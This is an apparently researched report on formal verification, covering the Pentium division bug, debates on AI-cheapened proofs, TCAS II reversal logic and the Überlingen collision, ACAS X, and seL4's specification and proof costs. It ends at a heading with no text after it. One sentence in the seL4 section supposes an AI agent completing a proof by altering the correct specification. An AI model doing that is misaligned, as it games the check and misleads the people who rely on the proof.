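Chip design had a much easier specification problem, at least for arithmetic. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. By one estimate, the error affected about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Intel at first treated the bug as a minor technical problem, but after weeks of bad publicity agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

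The processor used a lookup table to divide. Intel stated that an error in a script had left out five entries. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip's circuitry and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, five of which caused wrong answers. If Shirriff is right, the fault was in mathematics that a proof could have checked.

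A proof needs something to check the design against, and here Intel could use a published standard, IEEE 754. For ordinary division, the standard's requirement is roughly:

*result* = round(*a* / *b*)

When the chip divides, it must return the exact quotient, rounded to a number that its format can hold. If the format held three decimal digits, 2 divided by 3 would have to give 0.667. The engineers don't have to ask customers to define division, and because the rule allows any method, the same specification applies to every algorithm and every later chip.

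John Harrison, an Intel researcher, used the HOL Light proof assistant to verify floating-point operations for the company's later Itanium processors. The proofs came in layers. The proof for a sine function, for example, assumed that a multiply-add instruction was correct, and others had to prove that instruction correct against the gate-level design. Harrison's slides, *Formal verification of floating point arithmetic at Intel*, give two reasons for working on floating point: it had caused trouble before, and it had a "quite clear specification". Intel also applied formal verification to other parts of its chips, such as control logic and the protocols that keep memory caches consistent.

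Intel also had a strong financial motive. Harrison (2005) reports in *Floating-Point Verification* that bugs in Intel's processor designs had increased fourfold over three generations. In *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, Harrison (2003) warned that a similar mistake could cost even more because Intel was bringing new products to mass production much faster. Intel had to pay for new chips, whereas a software company can usually send out a correction, and its users often bear the losses from the bug in the meantime.

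The chip maker Inmos had shown years earlier that the method worked. According to Woodcock and colleagues, Inmos began developing a floating-point unit conventionally in 1986, then started a formal development alongside it after realizing how much testing the unit would need. The formal development was at least three months faster, and each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. This is better evidence than most of the survey answers because Inmos ran both approaches on the same problem at the same time.

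Even so, when the Inmos team formalised the published standard, they found an error in it. The standard required chips to pass along diagnostic information about invalid operations in cases where this was impossible. Two bugs were also found later in the unit's low-level code. A translation program had introduced one, and a person optimising the translated code by hand had introduced the other. Both arose after the steps that the team had verified.

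### Would cheap proofs bring verification into the mainstream?

Intel had both a clear specification and a very expensive bug, so its experience does not settle which obstacle matters more for software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann thinks the cost of proof matters more. In *Prediction* (2025), he argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If AI does most of that work, verification becomes worthwhile for many more programs.

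Proof also suits language models unusually well. A model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, tells Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that users can export Lean proofs and run them through separate checkers, two of which are themselves verified. AI-generated code increases the demand for proof, because people would otherwise have to review all of it. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will then move to the specification, but considers this progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could also translate between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of mistranslation manageable.

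Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* makes the opposing case, though not as a direct reply, since it began as part of a talk in late 2024. Galois verifies software for clients, including the cryptographic systems described in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022). Its essay distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can define one formally.

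According to Galois, the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, they change little when the system changes, and the system's designers and users agree on them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit such specifications and are also the main successes of formal verification. Kleppmann's examples of large verified systems, which are a kernel, a compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, fit this pattern.

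Galois supports its argument with its own attempt to formalise PDF, a project of several years for DARPA, the US military research agency. The finished specification did not match what real PDF readers did or settle what they should do, even though PDF had seemed a good candidate, with a maintained standard and many working readers. Users tend to blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad.

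Galois's clients often had no clear idea of what they wanted. Some gave two slides as their specification, and others gave 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When Galois found that a system departed from its documents, the client might reply that the difference didn't matter, or that the team had changed that behaviour six months earlier. If proofs become easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what to want.

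Galois has the better argument about complete specifications. Specifications may be much quicker to write than proofs, but once proofs are easy to produce, a firm will compare the cost of the specification with the cost of the bugs it would prevent. Specifications can be expensive. On the Canarsie subway line, formalising the requirements took about half the labour. AI will also improve the alternative most firms already prefer by making ordinary tests easier to write.

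The argument is weaker against partial specifications. As Wayne points out, developers can be sure that customers don't want crashes or security holes, even when they know little else about what customers want. Galois itself cites the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that programs written in its safe subset have no memory errors. Firms could adopt a lot of this kind of verification without describing everything their software should do.

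Jane Street, a trading firm, seems to be heading this way. For 25 years it had considered formal methods not worth the cost, except in special cases such as hardware design. In June 2026 Yaron Minsky announced that the firm was building a team to work on them. His reasons are close to Kleppmann's: AI lowers the cost of proof, and people now spend a lot of time checking agents' code, which is often overcomplicated and breaks rules the rest of the program relies on. Proof tools would also give the agents more precise feedback while they work. However, the models still needed human help with complex proofs.

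Jane Street is an unusual case, because it controls the programming language it uses and its programmers are eager for new type-system features. The firm was still hiring the team in June, so the announcement is evidence of changed expectations, not yet of results. It hopes to make formal methods as widely useful as its type system, which can already rule out data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. The firm can rule out data races without asking a customer, but someone there still has to decide how a trading system should treat an order that a client cancels halfway through.

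## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the specification itself was wrong

Intel could take its specification of division from a published standard, but the designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems had nothing comparable. They had to work out rules for when to advise pilots and when to change that advice, and the right rules depend on how pilots behave. TCAS II, the system that most airliners carry, had formal requirements that researchers checked by machine. Even so, a later version contained a rule that failed in the situation it was meant for, and in 2002 two aircraft collided in that situation.

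### What TCAS II does

TCAS II works independently of air traffic control. It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates their paths, and every second updates the time left until closest approach. Above about 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to traffic when 48 seconds remain. If the vertical gap still looks too small at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one issues "climb" and the other "descend".

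The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The designers expected a pilot to react to a first advisory within 5 seconds and accelerate the aircraft at a quarter of *g* until it was climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

### Checking the requirements for gaps and conflicts

In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1992), Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues set out formal requirements for TCAS II in a language they developed while working on the system. The language describes a system as a set of states, such as another aircraft being classed as a threat, and the exact conditions for moving between them. The conditions appear in tables of true and false entries, which engineers can read without much training in logic.

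Heimdahl and Leveson (1996), in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements*, then checked these requirements automatically for two properties. Requirements are complete, in this sense, if they give a response to every possible input, and consistent if they never give two conflicting responses. If *G*₁ to *G*ₙ are the conditions for the possible responses in some state, the tool had to establish that:

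*G*₁ ∨ *G*₂ ∨ … ∨ *G*ₙ is always true (completeness)

*G*ᵢ ∧ *G*ⱼ is never true for *i* ≠ *j* (consistency)

Suppose a draft uses the two time limits above, requiring a resolution advisory when less than 35 seconds remain and a traffic alert when more than 35 and up to 48 remain. The draft is incomplete because it has no rule for exactly 35 seconds. If the second rule instead covers everything up to 48 seconds, both rules apply at 30 seconds, and the draft is inconsistent unless it also specifies which rule takes precedence.

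*On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report, describes the task as determining whether large true-or-false formulas always hold. The tool could do this for a system as large as TCAS II because it examined the conditions directly, in small groups, without searching through every state the system could reach. It found missing cases and conflicts. It also raised false alarms, partly because it treated arithmetic comparisons as unrelated statements. For example, a tool of this kind cannot rule out a time that is both below 35 seconds and above 48.

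These are the same sorts of fault as the contradictions and missing cases that Praxis found in SHOLIS by proof, and here a tool found them automatically, without any information about the system's purpose. Because it lacks that information, the tool can establish that the requirements always give exactly one answer, but not whether the answer is right.

### The rule for reversing an advisory

Sometimes an advisory becomes the wrong one, usually because one of the pilots ignores it. If one aircraft descends when it should climb, the other should stop descending and climb. The version in use in the 1990s, 6.04a, could reverse an advisory only when the other aircraft had no TCAS. Version 7, whose last amendments date from 2000, extended reversals to encounters between two equipped aircraft. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on the 2002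 collision, version 7 could issue a reversal only if all of these conditions held:

- The predicted gap at the closest approach was larger in the new direction than in the old one, and larger than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.

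The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. But if two aircraft at the same height descend at about the same rate, one obeying TCAS and the other a controller, they stay within 100 feet of each other. The second condition therefore never holds, and neither crew receives a reversal.

A second problem made this worse. When a TCAS unit decided whether to keep an advisory, it projected its own aircraft's path on the assumption that the pilot would comply. If the pilot descended after being told to climb, the unit could keep predicting a safe outcome based on the climb.

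Heimdahl and Leveson's completeness and consistency checks came before this rule, but they would not have caught its flaw. The rule reverses the advisory if all four conditions (together, *R*) hold, and keeps it otherwise. Because *R* ∨ ¬*R* is always true and *R* ∧ ¬*R* is never true, the rule is complete and consistent whatever *R* contains. It would still have passed both checks if the designers had written 10 feet or 1,000 feet instead of 100.

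A different kind of formal check might have worked. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) explains that the designers introduced these reversals largely to cope with pilots who disobey. They could have stated that purpose as a property, such as requiring that a disobeyed advisory be reversed while there is still time to avoid a collision. A model checker could then have searched for a counterexample, but it would have found the case of the two descending aircraft only if its model allowed pilots to disobey.

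Analysts working for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, found the problem in early 2000 by simulating realistic encounters, including some in which a pilot follows a controller's late instruction that contradicts the advisory. They drafted a correction that year, before either of the two events that made the flaw well known.

### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan. A controller had told the 747's crew to descend, and they kept descending after a TCAS advisory to climb. The DC-10's crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. In *Japan Debates TCAS When Controllers Err*, Sekigawa (2002) writes that 677 people were at risk and that the Japanese investigation cited human error, panic, confusion and inadequate training. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the reversal logic as a contributing factor.

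Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

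The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew kept obeying the controller. Fourteen seconds after the first advisory, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster. They did, which reduced the gap between the aircraft. The two collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU names the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advisory as the immediate causes. It lists as systemic causes that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated a lone controller at night. It does not list the reversal logic as a cause. Simulations showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The investigators also thought that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had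 not reacted.

The contradictory rules were also specification errors, in instructions written for people. One paragraph of the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. Another made air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for when the crew had lost contact with controllers. A consistency check might have exposed the conflict if anyone had formalised the manual.

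The reversal fault was clearly in the requirements, not the code. The BFU reports that the alerts in both aircraft followed the logic's design, and that TCAS issued no reversal because the conditions for one were not met. Chabert writes that TCAS "operated according to its specification" but that the purpose of the reversal logic "was not achieved". The reversal conditions were part of the common TCAS II standard, so any version 7 unit that met it had the same flaw. A proof that the software in either aircraft met the standard would have been sound but would not have prevented the collision.

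How much a better rule would have helped is less certain. When EUROCONTROL replayed the encounter with the correction drafted in 2000, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. This seems likely, since they had followed every earlier advisory. The flaw probably removed the last good chance of preventing the Überlingen collision, though it did not start the chain of events that led to it.

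### Correcting the requirements

The first correction would have helped in only about half of the relevant cases. When two TCAS units conflict, the one with the lower transponder address has priority, and only that unit could start a reversal. If the disobedient pilot was in the other aircraft, detecting the disobedience did not help. Under the revised correction, which went into version 7.1, each unit monitors whether its own aircraft is following its instructions and, if not, uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its predictions. The revision also allows reversals between aircraft less than 100 feet apart vertically.

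Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, report how the aviation authorities' experts estimated the danger. One large European airline had two such events in 14 months, at 30,190 flight hours a month, which is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The experts put the chance that an event would end in a collision at 4.6 × 10⁻³. With 12.5 million flight hours a year over Europe, the expected number of collisions was:

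4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ × 12.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 0.27 a year

This is about one collision every four years, but the estimate is based on only two events. Uncertainty in the event rate alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about one collision a year to one in 30 years. Even one in 30 years would be serious. Investigators found more events wherever they set up monitoring, and by 2006 they knew of twelve.

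Several teams then simulated millions of encounters to test the correction. They measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. The table gives the results Zeitlin and colleagues report for encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft does not respond to its advisories.

| Team | Model of air traffic | Version 7 | Corrected version |
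|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | US | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | European | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | International standard | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team | International standard | 11.0% | 7.0% |

All the teams found an improvement. But two of them started from the same international traffic model and obtained ratios of 42.2% and 11.0% for version 7, so the figures depend heavily on how each team set up its simulation. The comparison between versions is much more reliable than any single figure.

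The simulations also showed that which rule was safer depended on how often pilots followed advisories. If they followed more than about 99% of them, version 7 would be very slightly safer, because the corrected logic would occasionally reverse an advisory when it should not. At lower rates, the corrected version is clearly safer. Analyzing the requirements alone could not have shown how pilots respond, but recordings from the airspace around Boston showed that most did not respond both promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high proportion moved in the wrong direction.

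Checking the wording still helped. Reviewers who read the draft pseudocode for the correction, independently of the simulations, found "a few significant logical errors". They also produced decision tables of the old and new rules.

Version 7.1 corrected another misjudgement about pilots. Version 6.04a used the spoken advisory "reduce climb", which some pilots took to mean "climb". Version 7 replaced it with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which does not tell the pilot which way to adjust. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that crews moved the wrong way in close to 5% of first advisories of this type. In France in 2003, an Airbus crew climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute received an advisory to reduce their climb rate to 1,000 and instead increased it to more than 6,000. The aircraft passed another Airbus with 300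 feet of vertical separation. Version 7.1 changed the wording to "level off, level off".

The standard for version 7.1 was ready in 2008, eight years after the simulations had exposed the reversal flaw. The European Union did not require it on existing aircraft until December 2015. Engineers can correct a specification document fairly quickly, but this error was also built into equipment throughout the world's airline fleet.

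### ACAS X: rules computed from costs

An optimiser computes most of the advisory rules in ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. People supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and small for an alert, with a further small penalty for a reversal. The optimiser then computes the advice with the lowest expected total penalty.

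The calculation runs backward from the closest approach. A state *s* includes the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time remaining and the current advisory. The lowest expected cost from that state is:

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′) ]

Here *a* is a possible advisory or no advisory, *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the aircraft will be in state *s*′ one step later. The costs at the closest approach are known, so the optimiser can calculate the earlier costs by working backwards one second at a time. It stores the results in a table, and the onboard equipment looks up the lowest-cost advisory, allowing for errors in its measurements.

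Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.001 for an alert. If an alert would cut the probability of a near-collision from 0.004 to 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.002 with the alert and 0.004 without it, so the system alerts. If an alert would only cut the probability from 0.0015 to 0.0008, the expected penalty is 0.0018 with the alert and 0.0015 without it, so the system stays silent even though an alert would make a near-collision less likely.

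This approach deals with some of what went wrong in version 7. The model can include pilots who react late or not at all, and frequent reversals now carry a penalty that a serious enough danger outweighs, whereas version 7 had an absolute condition. The right size for a penalty can't be measured, so the designers chose a set of penalties, computed a table, simulated it on large numbers of encounters, and had experts examine the collision risk, the number of alerts and any odd advice. Then they changed the penalties and repeated the process. In these simulations ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS II, with fewer alerts. The specification is now the traffic model and the penalties, and people validated it mainly by looking at the behaviour it produced.

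### What proofs about ACAS X found

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table without using the optimiser's probabilities or costs. A hybrid system combines separate decisions, such as advisories, with continuous motion. The researchers worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe, and proved the result with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

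A simple case shows the kind of condition involved. Two aircraft are level at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb. The pilot reacts after a delay *d*, accelerates upward at *a* until the aircraft is climbing at speed *v*, and must gain a height *H* before the aircraft are horizontally close. The advisory is safe if the time available is more than:

*d* + *H*/*v* + *v*/(2*a*)

With a delay of 5 seconds, a required gap of 100 feet, a climb rate of 25 feet per second and an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft needs about 10.6 seconds. Under these assumptions, an advisory with 12 seconds left is safe, but one with 9 seconds left is too late.

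When the researchers compared their conditions with the advice of a development version of ACAS X, they found states in which the advice was not safe by their theorem. Each counterexample may be a real fault, such as a poor entry in the table. It may also be a deliberate trade-off, since the optimiser accepts a small risk to avoid many needless alerts. Or a later advisory may still keep the aircraft safely apart, a possibility the researchers afterward added to their definition of safety. Engineers can use the proof to find these states, but they have to decide which explanation applies.

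The 2015 theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed and that the pilot follows the advisory within stated limits. It therefore does not cover a case like Überlingen, where one pilot obeyed and the other did the opposite. Simulation can include such pilots, which is a good reason to use it alongside proof.

ACAS Xu, a version of the system for drones, had tables too large for some aircraft equipment, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks and found an input for which one network violated a property it should have had. Some of the properties cover cases where the right answer is fairly obvious, such as a distant and much slower intruder. Such properties are much harder to write for close encounters, where the best advice depends on the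 traffic model and the penalties assigned to different outcomes.

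## The seL4 kernel: what a complete specification and proof cost

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, and a single bug in it can damage anything on the machine. Its designers can mostly decide for themselves how it should respond to each request, so they have a much better chance of writing a complete specification than the designers of a collision avoidance system, who have to predict what pilots will do. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles only basics such as memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Galois counts microkernels among the systems best suited to formal specification, so seL4 is a favourable case for judging how much work a complete specification and proof take.

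A team based mainly at the Australian research centre NICTA and UNSW Sydney wrote seL4 and proved the functional correctness of its C code in Isabelle. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of a proof they have not done yet. The team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, a date the seL4 Foundation celebrates.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail:

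- The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, including its error messages. It uses sets, lists and trees, and ignores how the kernel stores them.
- The executable specification defines how the kernel does it, with particular algorithms and data structures. Programmers wrote it as a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
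- The C code is the programmers' own translation of the prototype into a faster language.

The scheduler shows how the levels differ. It decides which thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification lets it pick any runnable thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches queues from the highest priority down and rotates among threads of equal priority. If thread A has priority 5 and threads B and C have priority 3, and all three are runnable, the abstract specification allows any of them or the idle thread, while the executable specification allows only A. The C code also chooses A, but it uses pointers and packed bits to do so.

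The team proved that each level refines the one above. A relation *R* connects each detailed state *s* with a matching abstract state *σ*, and the proof has to establish, for every step of the detailed system:

if *R*(*s*, *σ*) and *s* → *s*′, then *σ* → *σ*′ for some *σ*′ with *R*(*s*′, *σ*′)

Refinement means that the abstract system can match whatever the detailed system does. The design proof established this between the abstract and executable specifications, and the code proof between the executable specification and the C code. Together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification. Both proofs hold no matter what the programs running on the kernel do, because the model allows any behavior from those programs, including malicious behavior.

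The abstract specification deliberately left scheduling open so that the team could try other schedulers later without rewriting it. As a result, a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it, even though the computer would never do any work. An AI agent that received only the abstract specification could have proved such a scheduler correct, but seL4's programmers could not, because their C code also had to match the executable specification.

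### What the work cost

The 2009 figures break down as follows:

| Work | Effort | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Haskell prototype | 24 person-months | 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | 2 person-months | 8,700 lines of C |
| Design proof | 8 person-years | 110,000 lines of proof |
| Code proof | 3 person-years | 55,000 lines of proof |
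| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years | not listed separately |

The specification, prototype and code took about 30 person-months. The proof work took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4, and produced 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs. That is roughly 3,500 printed pages, according to *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW research group behind seL4.

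Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, calculated that seL4 cost $362 per line of code. They estimated that a team using the same methods and tools could build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, at $127 per line. Under a standard cost model, developing seL4 without a proof would take 4 person-years, so a repeat would cost about twice as much as unverified software. An industry rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of security certification, which does not require a proof about the code. However, the estimate for a repeat seems to assume a team that already knows how to do this kind of proof.

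The abstract specification took less than 2% of the total effort, whereas formalising the requirements for the Canarsie subway line took about half. The seL4 figures therefore support Kleppmann's view that specifications take much less effort than proofs, at least when experts design a system to suit their own specification. But the figure of four person-months covers writing the specification, and the team corrected it extensively during the proofs. The specification was also more than half as long as the C code, so someone who wants to know exactly what the proof guarantees has to read thousands of lines of logic.

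Invariants took 80% of the effort on the design proof, or more than six person-years. Many of them concern memory. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must confirm that nothing still refers to that block. Searching the whole system would be slow, so seL4 checks a single pointer. This is safe only because of a chain of invariants, one of which is that every object in use has an entry in the kernel's record of access rights. For each invariant, the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves it, including operations that seem unrelated.

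### How the proofs corrected the specifications

The design proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected faults in algorithms or design, and the rest were made to simplify the proof. The faults included missing checks on input from user programs, side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation, and assumptions that did not always hold. A surprisingly large number were typing mistakes in the executable specification, which the team had already tested fairly well.

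The C code had 160 known bugs. Student projects and work on a version for another processor exposed 16 of them before the code proof had properly begun, and the proof exposed the other 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or changes that a programmer had not carried through. For example, one processor's interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for 255, but one place tested for zero. Many of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, which Klein and colleagues attribute to the precise, already verified design that the programmers followed.

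The code proof led to 78 more changes in the specifications. In 34 of these, the team added a limit of the real kernel that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers.

A failed proof can show that two descriptions disagree, but not which is wrong. Suppose a user program passes the kernel a position in a table, and the executable specification uses it without checking that it falls within the table. The proof fails, and somebody has to decide whether the kernel should reject the request, and with which error, or whether an earlier step should have ruled out the bad value. On seL4, the people doing the proofs made such decisions with the kernel's designers, and Klein and colleagues write that being able to change code in discussion with the designers was essential to finishing on time. An AI agent could find the same disagreements, but if it is allowed to edit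 both descriptions and its only goal is to complete the proof, it could settle a disagreement by changing the description that was right.

The published count of about 250 corrections combines both specifications, so it does not show how many faults were in the abstract specification and how many were in the prototype's design. It also covers only faults that made the proof fail. If the designers had the same wrong idea when they wrote both specifications, the two would agree and the proof would succeed. Someone would have to notice the mistake without the prover, as engineers did with some of the SHOLIS faults.

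### Information leaks that the specification allowed

Klein and colleagues checked the abstract specification itself by proving that it has properties closer to what users want. One is integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authorisation. The proof took 7.4 person-months. The team could work on the abstract specification alone because the refinement proofs extend the result to the C code.

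Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn data without authorisation, was harder to prove because the specification left some choices open. If a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1, a kernel that copies a secret bit into that variable meets the specification but reveals the secret. The team spent 18.5 person-months replacing such choices with fixed rules and repairing the proofs.

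The team also had to change the scheduler. The original scheduler's choice of the next program could depend on what other programs were doing, so one program could signal to another by being busy or idle. The new scheduler can divide programs into groups and run the groups in a fixed rotation. The 2009 proof also held for the old scheduler, because the specification allowed it to pick any runnable thread for any reason. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months and revealed other leaks, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team dealt with most of these by restricting how users may configure the system.

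Even this theorem does not cover timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, which may depend on a secret such as an encryption key. seL4's functional specifications do not describe how long anything takes, so no proof based on them can rule out this attack. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the guarantee against leaks holds only for channels that appear in the hardware model.

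To rule out timing leaks, the researchers need a specification that includes time, which processor makers do not provide. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that the official descriptions of processor instructions deliberately omit timing. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a progress report by Rob Sison of UNSW on verifying protection against these leaks, so the work was still unfinished 17 years after the first proof.

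### The assumptions and the record since 2009

The original proof assumed that the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware were all correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. A separate tool proves that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does in the correctness proof. Developing this check took about two person-years. In 2014 it worked for all the originally verified functions at a moderate level of compiler optimisation, which typically made the kernel 15 to 25% slower than the usual level did.

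The seL4 Foundation still lists as assumptions that the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct. It also lists the assumption that devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. Anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to ensure this separately, for example by verifying the network card's driver.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. The foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs are public, so outsiders could have contradicted this claim. Bugs in other verified systems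 have also been mostly outside what their proofs covered.

This is strong evidence that the proof rules out the errors it should, but much weaker evidence that the specification is right, because the foundation counts only departures from the specification. The developers still test verified code to confirm that the kernel's calls behave as intended, which the foundation describes as "testing the specification".

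The team has also had to keep the proofs up to date. The cost of a change depended less on its size than on how many invariants it affected:

- A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to verify.
- Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A faster way to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code but broke basic invariants about access rights. Redoing the proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

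By March 2026, according to Heiser, the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. They covered only one processor core at a time, and he expected the proof for the version that strictly limits processor time in 2027. Later that year, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reported that the confidentiality proof also covered 64-bit Arm processors.

Heiser also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would then need about 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. If designers could split it into ten independent parts of equal size, the effort would fall to 110 person-years, but real parts are seldom independent. Heiser thinks the manual effort was justified for seL4 only because so many products can reuse the kernel. It already runs in commercial electric cars, for example.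 AI could greatly reduce the effort each proof takes, but people would still find large, tangled specifications hard to check.

### Verisoft XT: specification as the bottleneck

A German project called Verisoft XT tried to verify parts of PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), Baumann, Beckert and colleagues conclude that verification tools had become powerful enough for such systems, and that the bottleneck was specification. The Verisoft team annotated the C code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and a tool called VCC then searched for the proofs automatically. This is closer to a future in which AI does the proving than the work on seL4, where the team guided Isabelle through the proofs by hand.

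PikeOS already existed, and the team could not change its code to make verification easier. Its extensive documentation left important behaviour implicit. For example, according to the manual, one call sets a thread's priority and returns the previous one. Suppose a thread with priority 10 makes this call to change its priority to 20, but another thread interrupts the call and sets the priority to 15. The call may then return 15, although the priority was 10 when the thread made the call. The manual does not cover this case, so whoever formalises it has to decide whether 15 is correct. The team could write a first draft of many annotations by reading the code, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this risks copying the code's mistakes into the specification.

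Most of the annotations, however, did not describe what users wanted. VCC checks each function separately, relying on the stated conditions of the functions that function calls. A postcondition therefore has to be strong enough for the callers' proofs but weak enough to prove for the function itself, and changing one postcondition often means changing several others. In part of the memory manager, the annotations were five times as long as the code.

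The two projects seem to disagree about specification partly because the seL4 team counted invariants as proof work, while the Verisoft team counted them as specification. An AI agent can reasonably take over writing invariants, because a wrong one usually makes a proof fail, and an unhelpful one does no harm if the requirements are still proved. A wrong requirement is more dangerous because the proof can succeed anyway, so someone still has to decide requirements such as what the priority call should return.

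VCC did not mark which annotations were requirements and which only helped the prover. Baumann and colleagues recommend keeping the two apart, for example by putting requirements in the header files that list a program's public functions and the rest in the code itself. If an AI agent writes thousands of annotations, this separation would let people concentrate on the much smaller number that define what the software must do.

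## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

seL4's defect record comes from its own foundation, but several groups of researchers have gone looking for bugs in verified software that other people had built. They found bugs in every system discussed below, though very few in the code that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs that affected running software were in unverified code. The errors in specifications had mostly done no harm, because the programmers had written better code than the specification required.

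### An audit of three distributed systems

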